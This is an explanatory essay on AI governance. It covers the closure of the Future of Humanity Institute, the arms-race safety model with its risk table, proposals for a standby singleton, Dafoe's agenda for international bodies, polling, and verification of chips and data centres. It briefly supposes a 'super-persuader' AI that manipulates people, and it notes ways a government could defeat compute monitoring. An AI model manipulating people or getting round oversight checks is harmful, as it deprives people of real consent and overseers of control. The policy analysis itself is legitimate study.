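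The parent institute did much worse. In 2020 the faculty stopped it from raising money or hiring, so a large part of the £13.3 million went unspent. Sandberg describes a "gradual suffocation" by bureaucracy, and says getting one small grant into the institute's account took 308 emails after the funder and the university had approved it. In late 2023 the faculty announced it wouldn't renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

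This is one side's account of how the institute fell out with the university, but Sandberg also admits that the institute neglected university politics, misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages, and kept its informal structure after outgrowing it.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts the old worry about arms races into a mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

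A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins safely if *e* is 0, but considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, *s*, and have the same chance of winning. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But there was a 1/*n* chance that it would have won anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

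*s* × *e* / µ = 1 / *n*, so *s* = µ / (*e* × *n*).

(If the answer is more than 1, they choose complete safety.)

When µ is 1, two bitter rivals with an enmity of 1 therefore choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. Five such rivals choose 0.2, which gives an 80% chance. For the same µ, the paper's formulas give the following risks, depending on what the teams know about capabilities.

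| | Teams know nothing | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the first column, merging five bitter rivals into two lowers the risk from 80% to 50%. Halving the enmity between those two eliminates the remaining risk. In this model, then, trust can reduce risk as much as consolidation can, which matters to anyone who wants the benefits of a singleton without creating one. The model also assigns no risk to a single team, because it would have nobody to beat, and so leaves out the possibility that a lone project could make a terrible mistake.

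Surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. If every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but its lead limits how careful it can be. With an enmity of 1, a team that is 0.1 ahead can choose a safety level of at most 0.1, because if it were any more careful, a rival that takes no precautions would overtake it. Teams that don't know their relative position can't match their precautions so precisely to their lead.

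Inspections could still help despite this result, because the teams in the model learn about each other's capabilities but never about each other's precautions. If an inspector could confirm every team's safety level, the teams could agree to be careful and catch any that weren't. Armstrong and colleagues allow for such agreements, but point out that secrecy about capabilities can also make it harder to build the trust these agreements need. The ideal inspector would report on precautions without revealing capabilities, which is the kind of selective disclosure that structured transparency aims for.

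The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure µ or *e*. If µ were 2, so that skill mattered more and risk-taking less, two teams that knew nothing would be perfectly safe even as bitter rivals. Real AI companies also sell products during the race, and customers punish at least some kinds of carelessness. The model is more useful for showing that having fewer teams usually helps, that reducing hostility always helps, and that it helps to use technical approaches in which cutting corners gains little.

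### Policy for a world with superintelligence

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2016, revised 2018), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn asked what good policy would look like if superintelligence were on its way this century. They considered how far that prospect should move people away from their initial political positions, without defending any one political theory. They called this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical term for a map with an arrow at every point.

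For example, people disagree about how much the rich owe the poor. The authors imagined an economy so large that 5% of its output would give everyone on Earth $40,000 a year. For 7.6 billion people that comes to $304 trillion, which would require a world economy about 75 times its size in 2017. Someone who opposes a basic income today might accept one if it took only 5% of output. The authors argued that how generous the winners were would then matter less than whether they were generous at all.

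They sorted their recommendations under four headings: efficiency, allocation, population and process. Under allocation, they restated the moral case for the common good principle, using the example of a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI but would still share the risk. Under population, they worried about digital minds that could copy themselves before an election. A democracy would have to deny some digital minds equal votes, limit copying, or let people buy influence by paying for more voters.

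The singleton appears under efficiency, in a recommendation called "conditional stabilization". Under this recommendation, someone should be able to take drastic measures in time if a failure of global coordination would otherwise end in catastrophe. That might require "a feasible option (for some actor or actors) to establish a singleton", set up intensive global surveillance or suppress dangerous knowledge. Another possibility mentioned is to favour a development path that would give someone a decisive strategic advantage to use if necessary.

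Other items on the list pull in the opposite direction. Bostrom and colleagues wanted to avoid needless concentration of power, and warned that automated police and surveillance could let a regime survive without public support. They also discussed a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. Consent might then count only if the person had their own capable AI adviser. This condition is a good answer to the passage in *Superintelligence* in which a leader uses irresistible propaganda to persuade other nations to disarm.

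The paper shows this conflict clearly but doesn't settle it. Somebody has to decide that a catastrophe really is coming and that nothing milder will work. The paper also calls for governments to be able to impose global arrangements much faster than they can negotiate treaties, which would leave others less time to check that decision. The vector field doesn't help much either. It can support valuing a standby singleton more than people do now, but someone deeply opposed could move a long way and still be against it.

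### Dafoe's questions

*AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018) set out a research agenda for the new field, made up largely of questions. The first part covers what AI can do and how fast it is improving, and the second covers how companies, governments and the public will compete over it. The last part, which Dafoe admitted was the least developed, covers what institutions people would build if they could cooperate well enough.

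Dafoe listed four ways advanced AI could lead to catastrophe, starting with totalitarianism. The others were war between great powers, AI systems that don't share human values, and competition that slowly forces everyone to give up what they care about. The list included both Caplan's fear and Bostrom's, and a remedy for one risk could make another worse. Dafoe saw a tension between security and autonomy and asked, "What are the least infringing possible stabilization arrangements?" Bostrom had mostly asked which arrangements would be strong enough. Answering Dafoe's question means comparing institutions to find the weakest one that works.

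He described four kinds of international body, from weakest to strongest:

1. An agency that sets safety standards, so that everyone knows what counts as compliance.
2. An agency that also inspects, rules on violations and authorises states to impose sanctions, as the World Trade Organization does.
3. An agency strong enough to enforce the rules itself.
4. An agency that controls the dangerous technology and lets no state have its own, as the Baruch Plan intended for nuclear energy.

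Dafoe thought the first was almost certainly feasible. Only the last two put an enforcer above the great powers, and even they wouldn't be singletons in Bostrom's sense if their authority were limited to AI.

Dafoe also suggested that states would be most likely to agree if both sides saw great danger in failing to, trusted each other, and could define compliance and check it quickly. It would also help if the others had time to respond before a cheat gained an advantage. AI seemed to fall short on most of these conditions. He did think China and the West got on fairly well compared with the rivals in earlier arms races, but this judgement looked much weaker after the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022. He also hoped new technical tools could make compliance easier to check, and developing them became one of the field's main projects.

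Work on the older question continued. In a study supervised by Garfinkel, Assadi asked whether only a world government could stop competition from deciding the future.

### What Americans wanted

Dafoe wanted researchers to study public opinion because voters can overrule officials. His example was Sputnik, the first satellite. American intelligence already knew how far the Soviet programme had got, and the Eisenhower administration tried to convince the public that the launch wasn't important. The public was alarmed anyway, and within months the government changed its technology policy and created the research agency now called DARPA.

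In June 2018 the polling firm YouGov questioned 2,000 American adults for Dafoe and his colleague Baobao Zhang. Of these, 41% supported developing AI and 22% opposed it, while 82% thought that AI and robots needed careful management. Twelve percent expected an extremely bad outcome, possibly human extinction, if machines could do almost all paid work better than the typical person. Half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to build AI in the public's interest, and almost as many had that much confidence in the American military.

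Americans have since become more worried about AI. The Pew Research Center found in June 2025 that 50% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. In a Gallup survey that spring, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* face a similar choice between safety and speed.

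These large majorities favour caution at home, but that doesn't show that Americans would let foreign inspectors into an American data centre or give an international agency the power to close one. A country's voters also can't slow down its rivals, so a government could agree with the 80% and still feel it had to race.

### Watching computers

Leading AI models now need huge numbers of specialised chips, so governments could monitor computers instead of researchers. GovAI lists the governance of computing power among its four main research questions. In 2024 Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, some of them at GovAI, explained that chips are a good place to start because only a few companies can make the best ones, and because governments can count chips, find them and block their sale, whereas ideas can spread unnoticed.

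A large data centre is also hard to hide. An advanced chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, uses about 1.4 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, as much as roughly 115,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the building, and the electricity company knows about it.

An inspector who has found the building still doesn't know what the chips inside are doing. In July 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways for states to check. One uses security features in the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for instance through programmes that protect whistleblowers. If each had an even chance of detecting a violation, and their failures were unrelated, a violation would escape all six less than 2% of the time. But a government that controls the building, the chips and the staff could probably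 defeat several at once. Baker and colleagues also warned that many of the tools didn't exist yet or hadn't been tested against serious attacks, and that the system would need protection against abuse.

Monitoring data centres avoids some of the worst features of Bostrom's freedom tag. If there were 1,000 large sites, software that wrongly flagged 0.1% of them would produce one false alarm, compared with 8 million if it monitored everyone in the world. Inspections would also apply to the companies and governments that own the sites, and would examine chips rather than people's private lives.

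Monitoring chips could still compromise the privacy of the people who use them. A device that could read everything a chip was doing could also read what customers had typed, so it would have to report only the amount and type of computing. This is another use for structured transparency, which Sandberg connects with the institute's work on cryptography, including a 2016 workshop with Vitalik Buterin and Wei Dai.

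Monitoring chips also becomes more like watching people as the limits become stricter. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft treaty to prevent superintelligence. It would cap the training of a model at 10²⁴ calculations and require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. The chip threshold follows roughly from the training cap, since an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second in training, and 16 of them would take about five years to reach the cap. But 16 chips fit in two servers and use about as much power as 18 homes, so satellites would not find them.

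Better training methods will also push the limits down. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 64,000 chips today would take 1,000 after four years. The draft treaty deals with this by also banning some kinds of research, but a government can't enforce that ban by counting chips. It has to know what researchers are working on, which brings back the surveillance of people that counting chips was supposed to make unnecessary. Monitoring data centres is therefore much more attractive as a way to gain a few years than as a permanent arrangement. It also does nothing to stop someone from making a dangerous germ without a large computer.

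### December 2026

Even the easier kind of monitoring would need an agreement between the governments whose companies own the chips. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The independent checks could become something like Dafoe's first or second model. The compact is still a proposal, and a statement of principles wouldn't give anyone the right to enter a data centre.

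In September 2026, the American government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with incidents, Axios reported. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay under human control. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

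A communication channel for incidents could calm a frightened government, but it can't restrain one that expects to gain by cheating. Restraining that government under Dafoe's second model requires a definition of compliance and someone to verify it. An inspector has no way to verify compliance with an unwritten promise about military decisions.
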